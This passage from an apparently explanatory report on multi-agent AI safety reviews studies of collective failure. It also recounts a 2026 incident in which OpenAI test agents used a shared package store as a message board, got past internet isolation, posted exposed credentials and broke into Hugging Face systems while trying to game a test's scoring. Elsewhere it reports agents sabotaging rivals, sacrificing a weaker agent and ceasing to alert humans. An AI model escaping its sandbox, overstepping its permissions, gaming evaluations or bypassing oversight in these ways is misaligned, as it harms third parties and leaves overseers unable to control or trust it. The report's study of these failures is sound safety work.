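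*Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026) used a task closer to real work. Twelve agents running Llama 3.1 8B each decided whether to pass a security alert to a human or dismiss it. They met in random pairs, gained points for making the same choice, and remembered their last five meetings. These remembered meetings served as the medium. The researchers then replaced some of the agents with attackers that always dismissed the alert.

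Before adding any attackers, the researchers measured how often an agent dismissed the alert when it remembered zero to five dismissals by others, and used these rates to forecast the effect of an attack. In groups of 12 with 2, 4 and 5 attackers, they predicted that the honest agents would dismiss the alert 60, 65 and 68 percent of the time, and the measured rates were all within one percentage point of the predictions. Forecasts for groups of 24 and 48 were also close, though usually slightly too high. However, the outcomes varied so little that guessing 65 percent every time would have come within 5 points of all three measured rates in the groups of 12.

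Measuring a single agent with made-up histories worked less well. It overestimated by 18 percentage points how often a group without attackers would dismiss the alert. Flint and colleagues had successfully predicted group behavior from one agent's responses, so the method can work, but its predictions need to be checked against a real group.

The attack did not have a lasting effect in these groups. When the researchers replaced six attackers with honest agents after 5 or 30 rounds, the average dismissal rate returned close to its earlier level. The fitted curve suggests that the effect died away because the gain was at most 0.90. A gain above 1 allowed the groups of De Marzo and colleagues to stay in their new state. The difference is not certain, because the margin of error for the 0.90 extends above 1.

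Magistrali and Shani did not find a critical number of attackers. They also made the alert in their main test deliberately ambiguous, so dismissing it was not clearly unsafe.

The share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention varies greatly. In Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), *Indirect tipping*, a committed 3 percent of a population running a DeepSeek model could replace one word with another, but reversing the change took more than 63 percent. The critical share depended on population size in small populations, but settled at a fixed value as the population grew. An attacker could sometimes reduce the total share needed by moving the population to a third word first, although fewer than a tenth of such detours helped.

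A stubborn minority may also prevent agreement without persuading anyone. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), making a tenth of the agents stubborn barely moved the average opinion, but for one small model it cut the share of runs that reached agreement from 91 percent to 17 percent. With four of the eight models tested, groups reliably reached confident agreement on false claims, however the agents were connected and without an attacker lying to them. Small shifts in individual exchanges added up across the group.

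### Conflicting orders and changed rules

A group can also go wrong when its operators give the agents conflicting tasks. Anthropic gave three instances of one model access to the same software and told each to rewrite it in a different programming language. At first, none knew about the others. Each task would have been ordinary for an agent working alone, but the three could not all succeed, and the agents began to sabotage each other. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down rival processes, and disguised their own code as another agent's.

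Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model, for up to four hours per run. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent locking out the others or with no settlement. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce, in some cases after one agent had used force and then undone it. The shared medium was the computer holding the software. Every run had three agents, so the experiment shows the effect of incompatible orders but cannot show whether the hazard begins at a certain number of agents.

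In *Institutional Red-Teaming*, Chen (2026) kept the agents and the task the same and changed only the rule for who is eliminated from the game when a common fund falls short. Three agents hold different amounts of money and decide how much to put into the fund. In one version, they have 1, 5 and 6 units, and the fund needs 10. The two richer agents can cover this between them, but if the rule eliminates the poorest agent, they can contribute too little and let that agent be eliminated.

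Over 33,924 games with seven models, changing only the rule shifted the average share of agents eliminated by 22 to 58 percentage points, depending on the model. In a single-round test with GPT-5.1, the poorest agent was eliminated in 22 percent of games when the rule's wording did not identify who would bear the loss, and in 81 percent when it did, although the payoffs were identical. Over repeated rounds, leaving out this information only delayed the poorest agent's elimination, because the agents worked out the rule from earlier eliminations.

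The shared medium was the common fund, and an agent playing alone would have had nobody to sacrifice. Chen's groups never had more than three members, so the experiments did not test how crowds behave. The results suggest that operators can make some groups much safer without retraining the model, but no rule was safest for every model, so operators would have to test each combination of rule and model.

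### Harmful acts that groups refused

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) report strong evidence against a general slide into bad behaviour. They trained a model to work in organisations of up to nine agents that share a message board, and rewarded the agents only for their collective result. At ten points during training, they tested whether groups would do things that a safe agent should refuse. They based the tests on the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

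In 300 runs with eight agents each, no agent took control from a human committee, although at every stage at least 88 percent considered doing so in their reasoning. No agent joined a simulated cyberattack, even under pressure from agents planted in the group. At least 99 percent of the agents asked to sign a falsified safety report refused.

If the runs were independent, 300 runs without a takeover would mean that the true rate was probably below 1 percent. That is reassuring for one organisation, but less so for a deployed population of millions. The researchers did not vary the size of the group in these tests, so they could not have found a threshold. The tests also concern acts that an agent can recognise as harmful. An agent has much less reason to refuse to ask for a slot in a queue or match a competitor's price.

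Reporting to humans was less reliable. In the takeover scenario, every group raised a concern with an independent inspector or the committee early in training, but from the halfway point at most 7 percent did. In the cyberattack scenario, the share of groups that alerted the responsible team fell from 77 percent to zero. Alerts about the falsified safety report also fell, but later recovered. Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting fell because training never rewarded agents for contacting anyone outside the group, but they did not test this explanation.

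## The attack on Hugging Face by a group of OpenAI agents, 2026

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents taking a test at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, in an attack that Zarov and colleagues later imitated. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, and nobody had told any of them to attack another company. OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of automated agents launching an attack without authorisation. Whether it is the same kind of hazard as the bridge and market cases depends on how harmless the agents would have been alone.

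### From a request for help to an attack

The agents were taking ExploitGym, which tests how well a model can exploit weaknesses in software. In each task, an agent must use a specific weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. Some tasks are accidentally impossible because the weakness does not lead to the flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model.

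OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, each in a separate virtual computer that was supposed to have no internet access. But they could all fetch software from the same internal package store. Agents discovered they could leave messages for each other there, and the store became their shared medium. The table combines dates from OpenAI and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date, 2026 | Event |
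|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note in the store asking others for a missing file; a message board grows from such notes |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the board |
| 27 June | Staff trace a security alert to agents taking ExploitGym, and let the test continue |
| 4 July | Heavy use by agents makes the store unavailable |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI repairs the store, which erases the board |
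| 8 July | An agent with an impossible task asks for help, and a new board forms |
| 10 July | An agent finds Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet and posts them |
| 11 July | Agents get into Hugging Face's internal systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks the agents out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents; it stops the test and makes the connection to Hugging Face |
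| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined the agents' messages and written reasoning (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They report that 53 agents had posted on the new board within three hours. By 13 July about 1,200 had used it, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. About 95 percent ran an internal research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

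Most of the attackers wanted to learn how ExploitGym was scored. Agents had found a shortcut to the flags within hours of the board's creation, but they believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the flags. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

The agents ran programs on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. The company detected the intrusion through its AI-assisted monitoring, replaced the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. A large share of the agents had already stopped running by the time Hugging Face locked them out. They stopped together at about 1:30 a.m. on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues could not establish why.

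Accounts differ on how much OpenAI knew about the first board. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026), based on a talk by OpenAI at a security conference, says the company discovered the messages and shut the board down. OpenAI later wrote that erasing the board was a side effect of the repair, and that the leaders of its response had not known the board existed. However, some staff had seen it in May and June.

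### How the agents influenced each other

The reasoning these models wrote out as they worked shows that other agents affected their decisions. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its task, but concluded, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another had paused because it thought it should not do unauthorised harm. When a third agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the paused agent treated this as permission and went ahead.

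The agents also built on each other's findings. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 20 percent of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack when one of them confirmed a way to read Hugging Face's files, and the share then rose quickly to more than 90 percent. Some agents ruined their own chance of passing the test to run experiments for the others, which an agent working alone would have had no reason to do. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached milestones that even a long-running single agent probably could not have reached, but they say it is hard to be sure without further experiments. They add that the group had not fooled the scoring program by 13 July.

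Agents also had reasons to join besides peer influence. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasons 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour. Of these agents, 97 wanted access to the scoring program or information about it, 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 wanted to help their peers. An agent could have several reasons, and the researchers had no time to check the classifications closely. Many agents might therefore have attacked as soon as they learned that it was possible, whether or not others were doing it. That would make them more like Germany's solar inverters, which all responded to the same reading, than like walkers on a bridge.

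Agents also used messages to restrain each other. One agent proposed emailing the owner of a dataset to request access, and asked the others to consent or object. Another objected that this would be manipulating a real person, and the first dropped the idea. OpenAI quotes agents that refused to join because the attack was unethical, and reports that some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. But such restraint was rare. Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that actually alerted one.

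### How harmless the agents were alone

An undisturbed medium here would be a package store with no messages in it, and some agents misbehaved even then. OpenAI reports that on 8 May, before the first note, an agent that could not reach the files for a spreadsheet task tried and failed to get around the block on internet access. On 13 May, another agent used a stranger's exposed credential to look for a missing file on Hugging Face. OpenAI does not link either act to encouragement from other agents.

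The agents on the board in July were also an unrepresentative sample. They were at most 6 percent of those OpenAI had launched, and they usually found the board while looking for a way to cheat. Of the tasks they discussed, 93 percent came from the 198 that no model had solved, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to take part. The high rate at which agents on the board joined in is therefore poor evidence of what the rest would have done.

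The agents' training and the test conditions made misbehaviour more likely. OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent and to collaborate, and some of this training took place while the first board was in use. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded cheating and improvised communication. For the test, it had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, and the models were less inclined to refuse hacking tasks. In a later experiment, giving a model the instructions and software used for ordinary ChatGPT users reduced its tendency to break into other systems, by a factor of more than 100 in the largest case.

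OpenAI's monitors, which read agents' reasoning for signs of misconduct, were not running on these tests. This helps explain why nobody intervened, but not why the agents attacked. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

So unlike pedestrians, these agents were not individually harmless. Many were already trying to cheat, and at least one had misused a stranger's credential without prompting from a group. Still, a sustained attack on a company is much more serious, and the board clearly made the attack larger and more capable. The incident is good evidence that a group can amplify existing misbehaviour, but much weaker evidence that it can turn harmless agents into harmful ones, because few agents without a reason to cheat ever saw the board.

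### Anderson's reading and later findings

In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, published by the Cooperative AI Foundation on 26 August 2026, Anderson uses the attack to argue that safety in individual agents often does not carry over to groups. On this reading, the group made its members' failings worse, because agents saw that their peers had begun the attack and took this as a reason to continue. Anderson suggests two ways to describe this. Contact with the group may have made each agent less safe, or the group may itself count as an agent that was less safe than its members. The first would be easier to test, by showing the group's messages to a single agent and seeing whether its behaviour changes.

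Anderson cautions that it is unclear how strong the spread was, and that agents probably would not have found the board unless they were already exploring ways to cheat. They may have been easy to influence because the messages justified what they were already doing. Anderson also calls the claims "somewhat speculative", since OpenAI had disabled monitoring, the models had reduced refusals, and nobody outside the company yet knew how much safety training they had received.

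Anderson wrote while outside investigations were still under way. The report by Wijk and colleagues, published the same day, confirms that agents followed each other's lead but also shows that many had their own reasons to attack. Commentators still disagree about which matters more. Leech and Fraser (2026), in *Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack*, emphasise the group and argue that agents gave the board about as much authority as their developer's instructions. OpenAI puts more weight on the models. In September, it attributed the intrusion to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks" (*The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*). A review, *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, objects that the company treats the problem as mostly prosaic and published almost none of the agents' reasoning.

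The outside investigation was also narrow. It concentrated on 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had asked for, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). It did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. Wijk and colleagues had six days on OpenAI's premises and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them.

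### The number of agents

Nothing is known about how the behaviour depended on the number of agents, because none of the published investigations varied it. Nor did any run the same agents on the same tasks without a message board. OpenAI did find that participation rose with the difficulty of the task and the amount of reasoning. Outsiders cannot repeat the test with different numbers of agents, because OpenAI does not give them access to the main model.

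The board's growth cannot show what effect the number of agents had, because time also passed and useful findings accumulated as more agents arrived. Participation jumped from 20 to more than 90 percent after a discovery, and nothing suggests that the group had just reached a critical size.

The number of agents could also have mattered in a simpler way, because one agent's discovery was enough for all of them. Nobody has measured how likely an agent is to find a way into another company's systems, but suppose the chance is 1 in 1,000. Among 20,000 agents, about 20 would then find one. If better safeguards cut the chance to 1 in 100,000, the probability that at least one agent succeeds would still be 18 percent, and with 200,000 agents it would be 86 percent. In this example, the risk rises steadily with the number of agents and has no threshold.

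The package store's failure on 4 July is more likely to be an example of a threshold. A store can handle only so many requests, and OpenAI blames the failure on sustained heavy use by agents. But OpenAI does not report how many agents were active or how many requests they sent.

### Separating the agents

Erasing the first board did not solve the problem, because agents could still write to the store and had a new board within days. Stopping the agents was not enough either, because on 19 July agents in a separate test, running a different internal model, found material that earlier agents had left in the store and used it to regain control of the store.

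OpenAI has since removed the store from this research environment and isolated risky work more strictly. It now requires monitoring of the agents' reasoning whenever it trains or tests models this capable with tools. It is also training models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. Isolation suits tests in which every agent should work alone, but it cannot protect agents that are supposed to work together, as OpenAI trains its models to do. So the safety of those agents depends more on how they respond to each other.

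## What the cases share, and whether AI fits the pattern

The eight cases differ in speed and severity, but in each, many agents acted on something they shared. The table compares how trouble starts, how much warning there is and what helps.

| Medium | Agents respond to | Common timing comes from | What must rise | Warning | Speed | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London footbridge | Sideways movement of the deck | Not needed | Walkers on the deck | Almost none | Minutes | Dampers |
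| Bridges under soldiers | A marching pace, then the deck's movement | Command, tune or deck | Men in step at the deck's own rate | Visible movement | Minutes | Breaking step, sound anchorages |
| Grandstands and floors | A beat | Music or chanting | People jumping together | Cracks, in one case | Seconds | Stiffer and stronger structures |
| Lane of traffic | The car ahead | Not needed | Cars per kilometre | Small changes in speed | Minutes | A few steadily driven cars |
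| Market price | Falling prices | The price itself | Sales after each fall, and their effect | Fewer offers to buy | Minutes; days in 2007 | Trading pauses |
| Electricity grid | Abnormal frequency or voltage | Identical settings | Power that disconnects at one reading | Smaller losses, sometimes | Seconds | Staggered settings, staying connected |
| Experiments with AI agents | Other agents' choices | Copies of one model | Number of agents, or the pull of a majority | Rarely measured | Rounds of a task | Different rules or instructions |
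| OpenAI's package store | Messages and discoveries | A posted discovery | Unknown | Weeks of messages | Hours | Isolation and monitoring |

Few of these remedies make the individual agents more careful. Most change the medium, or the way the agents connect to it.

### Conditions for a runaway disturbance

A disturbance runs out of control when agents respond to the medium, their responses enlarge the disturbance on average, and they add more to it than the medium absorbs. The cases suggest a fourth condition, that the disturbance grows faster than it is corrected from outside.

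Counting the agents is not enough to predict this, because some responses calm the medium, as one steadily driven car does in a jam.

Whether a growing disturbance does harm depends on how long people have to stop it. If it doubles at regular intervals,

time to act = doubling time × log₂(harmful size ÷ size when somebody notices)

Suppose people notice a bridge's sway at 5 millimetres and it becomes dangerous at 70, which is 3.8 doublings later. In the earlier example of a deck with a critical number of 167, the sway doubled every 157 seconds with 170 walkers and every 16 seconds with 200. Stewards would have ten minutes to clear the deck with 170 walkers and one minute with 200.

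Better monitoring gives little extra warning when a hazard grows quickly. A sensor ten times as sensitive detects the hazard 3.3 doubling times earlier, which is nearly nine minutes with 170 walkers but 53 seconds with 200. Such a sensor could add almost no warning among programs that respond within milliseconds, so the correction has to be automatic, like the five-second trading pause in the E-mini.

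### Critical numbers and common triggers

Only some of the hazards have a critical point at which small disturbances start to grow by themselves. On the Millennium Bridge, in dense traffic and in a falling market, agents respond to a change and their responses enlarge it. Whether the change dies out or grows depends on the number of people on the bridge, the spacing of the cars or the gain in the market. Jumping crowds, Germany's solar inverters and data centres that count voltage dips respond to a beat or a reading, and don't have to respond to each other's effects. Their combined push grows in proportion to their number. It can still exceed a limit, such as the load that breaks a stand, but small disturbances don't start to grow by themselves.

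The difference matters for anyone who runs a trial. Suppose a loop and a common trigger both become dangerous at 1,000 agents. With the common trigger, 500 agents produce half the dangerous effect, and engineers can extrapolate linearly from there. In the loop, 500 agents only double an outside disturbance, which looks reassuring in a trial, but 900 multiply it by ten.

The remedies also differ. Staggered settings broke up the common trigger in Germany, but different settings did not stop the loop in Spain. Extra damping raises a critical number, but it would not have saved the stand in Nijmegen, because the jumpers overloaded it without resonance. A common trigger can also start a loop, as when data centres in Virginia disconnected after a fault and the resulting high voltage caused others to disconnect.

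Hammond and colleagues describe both kinds of hazard for AI. They list feedback loops among the "destabilising dynamics" of groups, and treat similarity between agents as a separate source of failures that happen together. Most agents may run on a handful of models, because few companies can afford to train the best ones. Many apparently different agents could then act on the same signal at the same moment.

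### Shared software projects and online markets

Whether AI agents meet the four conditions depends on the medium. The table gives the state of the evidence for two media.

| Condition | Shared software projects | Online markets |
|---|---|---|
| Agents respond to the medium | Measured in experiments | Measured in simulated markets |
| Their average response enlarges a disturbance | Suggested by older models, whose changes conflicted more in larger groups | Supposed |
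| The medium absorbs less than they add | Seen once, when OpenAI's package store failed | Supposed |
| Outside correction is too slow | Seen once, in the Hugging Face attack | Seen with trading programs in 2010, supposed for AI agents |

In a software project, agents change the same code, queue for the same computers and read each other's summaries. Anthropic's experiments showed that newer models mostly avoided the conflicts that older ones ran into, with the same number of agents. But nobody has measured how hard agents push on a queue that is already full. If the queue rejects a share p of all requests, and an agent answers each rejection with m more requests,

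total requests = first requests ÷ (1 − p × m)

If an agent sends three more requests after each rejection and the queue rejects 20 percent of all requests, the total is 2.5 times the number of first requests. At 30 percent it is ten times, and at one third it grows without limit. The extra requests also raise the rejection rate, pushing it toward that threshold. On an idle queue, the same agent sends one request per job and looks well behaved.

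Small errors can also build up as text passes between agents. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and tested after each rewrite how well the model could answer factual questions from the new version. Correct answers fell from about 96 percent to under 60 percent by the eighth rewrite. Each rewrite lost an average of about 6 percent of the remaining accuracy, which a reader of any single rewrite might miss. GPT-3.5 is an old model, so the size of the loss is weak evidence about current ones.

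Mistakes in software projects are easy to correct because people can restore earlier versions of the code. That protection weakens if agents submit changes faster than anyone can review them. OpenAI's package store is the clearest failure so far, but it was part of a research environment, not an ordinary project.

In online markets, agents respond to prices. The AI sellers in Anthropic's simulated market matched each other to the penny, a gain of exactly 1, so a change in price neither faded nor grew as it passed from seller to seller. Slightly different rules could make it grow. Suppose one agent always charges 1 percent less than its rival, while the rival charges 5 percent more than the first because it has better reviews. Each rule is sensible alone, but together they raise the price by about 4 percent per round and double it in 18 rounds. Sellers who repriced weekly would have four months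 to notice before the price doubled, while agents that repriced every minute would double it in 18 minutes.

Buyers normally stop such a rise by refusing to pay. They would do so less reliably if their own agents judged a fair price from the current listings. Claims about how AI agents would behave on both sides of a live market are still supposition, and much of the argument about agent economies depends on them.

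### The argument that populations are the likelier danger

Hammond and colleagues make the broadest case, arguing that AI agents can together produce disastrous outcomes even when they are capable, have very similar objectives and are aligned, meaning that each acts according to the values and preferences of whoever it serves. As AI systems take over roles from people, networks may become larger, faster and more densely connected. Faults that are tolerable in one system could then compound, and gradual changes in individual systems could cause an abrupt change in the whole network.

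Thresholds can exist in variables other than the number of agents. In one study that Hammond and colleagues cite, the variable was how often learning agents tried new actions. Changing it could drastically alter which outcomes the agents settled into and how stable those outcomes were.

The argument that AI fits this pattern relies more on evidence from other complex systems than on evidence from AI. In 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no example in which advanced AI agents had formed a collective agent that posed an obvious risk, and they called discussion of the possibility speculative. The Hugging Face attack has since become an example of a serious group failure, but the agents involved were not harmless on their own.

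In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) apply the argument to trade. They expect agents that buy, sell and negotiate with each other to form an economy of their own. On the current path, it will arise by accident and be "permeable", meaning that trouble inside it can spread to the human economy. Agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, often too fast for people to oversee in real time. Competition could make this worse if users whose agents negotiate faster get better deals. Tomašev and colleagues suggest partly insulating the agent economy, for example with separate currencies for agents, but accept that a completely sealed one would be useless. No single actor can decide how permeable the agent economy becomes, because that depends on everyone's choices.

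They cite the 2010 flash crash as a warning. It is good evidence that automated trading can move too fast for people to correct and that a fall in prices can spread between markets. It does not show that AI agents would on average enlarge such a fall, which is necessary for a runaway.

Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, are more concerned with what the medium rewards. They imagine 100 fishing boats that receive a radio warning about whales. Ninety turn back, while ten keep fishing and bring home a catch. Next time, fewer captains may turn back. Bariach and Law fear that AI agents will face similar choices without the laws and reputations that restrain people. Because the ten boats are not harmless, the example is about mixed populations. Making nine in ten agents safe may not be enough if the tenth does better and others copy it.

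Großmann (2026) makes the claim that aligned agents can form a misaligned group central to *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*. Großmann argues that alignment "does not compose", so a guarantee for each agent does not extend to the group, nor does a guarantee for the group extend to the society around it. In one experiment Großmann reviews, agents with a shared cooperative goal began to pursue conflicting aims once they could talk privately, and their joint results got worse. In another, changing only the order in which the agents interacted substantially changed the group's decisions.

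Anthropic describes another experiment from this group, which compared single agents with teams that it calls AI organisations. The teams' solutions were more effective but less ethical. The wording of the agents' instructions affected this more than the team's structure did, so part of the cause was how each agent understood its own job. Großmann concedes that none of the studies establishes that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. The studies show that ordinary safety training does not reliably carry over to groups, which is a useful claim, though weaker than the one in the paper's title.

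Researchers have measured few thresholds for AI agents. In *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) propose a boundary beyond which a group of models becomes unstable even if every model stays aligned. They expect its position to depend on who communicates with whom, how well others can follow the agents' reasoning and how far the agents' goals drift apart, but they had not tested the idea. In *Agentic Microphysics*, Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026) note that a list of risks cannot show whether any of them appears only above a certain number of agents. They recommend building small groups in which researchers change one rule of interaction at a time, such as what agents can see or remember. Since people design those rules, they could also change any that prove dangerous.

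### The argument that single models are the larger danger

The opposing argument is that a single very capable system with a harmful goal might do irreversible damage on its own. Anderson describes the classic version of this fear as an agent that covertly pursues the same bad goal in every situation. Such an agent would have a reason to behave well until it could succeed, so there might be no minor accidents to learn from. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of this danger, wrote in a 2026 statement quoted by Großmann that "the only reasonable response is to stop AI development altogether" until someone has solved alignment.

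Developers have built safety rules on a milder version of the same idea. Since 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published frameworks that require stronger safeguards for a model that reaches a capability threshold, such as the ability to give substantial help with making a biological weapon. This approach is practical because one company can test one model before release and is responsible for the result, whereas nobody has that ability and responsibility for a population of agents from many companies.

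Evidence from groups of agents also suggests that the model matters. Hammond and colleagues report an experiment in which agents repeatedly chose whether to cooperate, and later generations could inherit successful strategies. Claude groups cooperated about 80 to 90 percent of the time throughout. GPT-4 groups started at around 70 percent and declined, and Gemini groups were often below 60 percent. All the groups played the same game, so the differences came from the models.

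Both sides can be partly right, as the formula for the critical number shows. Better training reduces what each agent adds to a disturbance, which raises the critical number, but wider use brings the population closer to it. If training cut each agent's contribution to a tenth while the number of instances grew twentyfold, their combined effect would still double. A model that could cause a catastrophe alone would have a critical number of one.

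Bariach and Law argue for more work on groups, but they also call the training of safe individual agents essential and say that aligning even one family of models is an unsolved problem. The single-model thresholds seem appropriate for harms that one system could cause alone, but a threshold in one model would be hard even to define for congestion, price swings and the spread of opinions.

### Whether many copies are really one agent

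If all instances of a model count as one agent, a failure of the group is a failure of the model. *The Pando Problem*, an essay named after a grove of aspens that share one root system, describes several ways to define an individual AI, which could be a single conversation or everything that runs on the same trained network. Training might strengthen the unity among instances that share a network. The essay suggests that a model that learns to split tasks among its instances may come to expect cooperation from similar models, even when someone has set them up to check each other.

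Groups can also count as agents in their own right. In *Q&A: Christian List on Swarms* (Franklin and Rachman, 2026), the philosopher Christian List discusses "group agency", the idea that groups such as companies and states are best understood as agents with goals. A company is not identical to any of its employees, so this idea gives little support to the claim that a group failure is only a model failure.

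The objection works well for common triggers. Anderson notes that when a situation leads one instance to misbehave, others are likely to misbehave in it too. Someone who finds that situation can learn a lot from testing a single instance, just as testing one German inverter at 50.2 hertz would have shown what 9 GW of them would do.

Treating a whole group as one agent works badly for feedback loops, because it doesn't remove the effect of the group's size. Even if a thousand walkers on a bridge were identical, there would still be a critical number of them, and it would still depend on the deck. In experiments by Flint and colleagues, changing only the size of a group could reverse its choice.

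The medium may even produce the agents' sense of being one agent. *When Models Identify as a Swarm* draws on research in which a conversation about something other than identity could shift whether a model identified with its instance, its persona or its underlying network. It suggests that OpenAI's agents may have drawn each other into a shared identity through the message board. This hypothesis is plausible, and if it is correct, an instance running alone need not have the same sense of unity.

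### What might absorb the trouble

Another objection is that society has plenty of damping, because institutions check decisions, companies use different models, and many procedures are slow. Großmann partly agrees with a related view, that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects people and institutions will continue to mediate. The reply is that institutions also change under pressure.

Many shared media rely on friction to keep use within their capacity. People could always send a public office hundreds of comments or applications, but few did because it took too much time and money. Suppose an office can read 100 comments a day and receives 80. If AI makes comments so easy to write that the office receives 400 a day, the backlog grows by 300 a day. More agents then add disturbance and also reduce the capacity to absorb it, so the number of agents rises while the critical number falls.

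Variety among models helps, but a handful of suppliers provides only a limited amount. Suppose the agents in a market divide evenly between five models, all instances of a model act together, and the models act independently. By the square-root rule, the typical combined push is still 45 percent of what it would be with one model. Reducing it to 10 percent would take 100 equally popular models. Variety also cancels only random differences, not a shared bias. The pedestrians on the Millennium Bridge were different people, but the deck's movement biased their steps in the same direction. Models with similar training data could similarly share a bias.

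Similarity also makes AI systems worse at checking each other. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that agents confirming each other's information may be "the same agent wearing different labels". Bisconti and colleagues likewise argue that AI supervisors can inherit the biases of the agents they watch or join the same feedback loop.

In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) accepts that the question of how a single model behaves still matters, but calls it "the wrong size for this world". Baronchelli proposes institutions with separate powers, as in financial markets, but thinks a worse arrangement is more likely, in which a few platforms tightly control their own agents and nobody can settle disputes between platforms. The automatic pause that stopped E-mini trading in 2010 supports the case for arranging powers in advance. Institutions supply damping only where they can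 act fast enough, and few have had to act at the speed of AI agents.

### Whether trouble would come early and in mild form

One hopeful reading of the cases is that a danger that grows with the number of agents may first appear as trouble that people can see and undo. The Millennium Bridge reopened with dampers, traffic jams dissolve, and the E-mini recovered the same afternoon. In experiments, groups of AI agents have mostly wasted work. If this pattern held, people could learn about dangerous populations of agents from minor failures, which a single model that hides its goals might never produce.

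But visible trouble is a warning only if someone is watching, recognises what it is and has the authority to stop it. Leech and Fraser stress that OpenAI repeatedly failed to detect or respond to its agents' activity over two months, although all of it took place on the company's own systems and in something close to English.

The first serious failure may also be severe. More than 200 people died at Angers, and all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power in 2025. No small failure gave warning of the problem with the German inverters. A problem that spreads from agent to agent can be hard to notice until late. Hammond and colleagues cite work showing that one image manipulated by an attacker could spread harmful instructions through a network of up to a million AI agents, with harmless agents passing them on. The number of steps needed grows only with the logarithm of the network's size.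 If the number of affected agents doubled at each step, reaching a million would take 20 steps, and only about 3 percent would be affected after 15.

Trouble can also outlast its cause. In simulations by De Marzo and colleagues, some groups kept an opinion that stubborn agents had imposed, even after those agents were gone. In another experiment, restoring a convention took a much larger number of committed agents than overturning it. A bridge deck comes to rest once people leave it, but agents that have a memory, or somewhere to leave notes, can continue from where earlier agents stopped.

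## What tests of a single model can and cannot show

The Millennium Bridge's engineers warned that a bridge's good record under smaller crowds does not show how it will behave at the critical load. In Ingenia, they called for standard design procedures to include a check for crowd sway. A safety test of one AI model involves only one agent, so it takes place far below any critical load. Such a test can still be informative if the tester measures the agent's response to a disturbance as well as its performance without one.

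### Two agents that each wait for permission

A property that holds for each agent alone can fail for the pair. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) study corrigibility, an AI agent's willingness to let people oversee it and switch it off. In an example from an early version of the paper, two countries each use an AI agent to watch for cyberattacks. When a threat appears, each agent can act at once, wait for a human's approval or switch itself off. The table gives the value of each outcome to the first agent.

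| First agent's choice | Other agent acts | Other agent waits | Other agent is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Wait | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A tester who switched off the second agent would see the first one wait, because waiting is then worth 5 and acting 4. The first agent also waits if it expects the second to wait. But if it expects the second to act, it acts too, because acting is then worth 3 and waiting 2. The second agent faces the same values, so both can end up acting and getting 3 each, although each would get 6 if both waited. With these values, an agent acts once it thinks the other is more than two thirds likely to act.

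The published version proves a more general result. The agents and the human now share the same goal, but the agents are unsure how much good or harm an action would do. The human knows, but sometimes makes the wrong choice. Waiting lets the human stop a harmful action, at the risk of stopping a good one. If an agent's estimate of an action's value follows a bell curve, a lone agent waits when

size of the expected value ≤ variance of the estimate ÷ (2 × β)

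where β measures how erratically the human chooses. An agent that is very unsure waits, and one that is confident of a good result acts. With a variance of 1 and a β of 1, the limit is 0.5.

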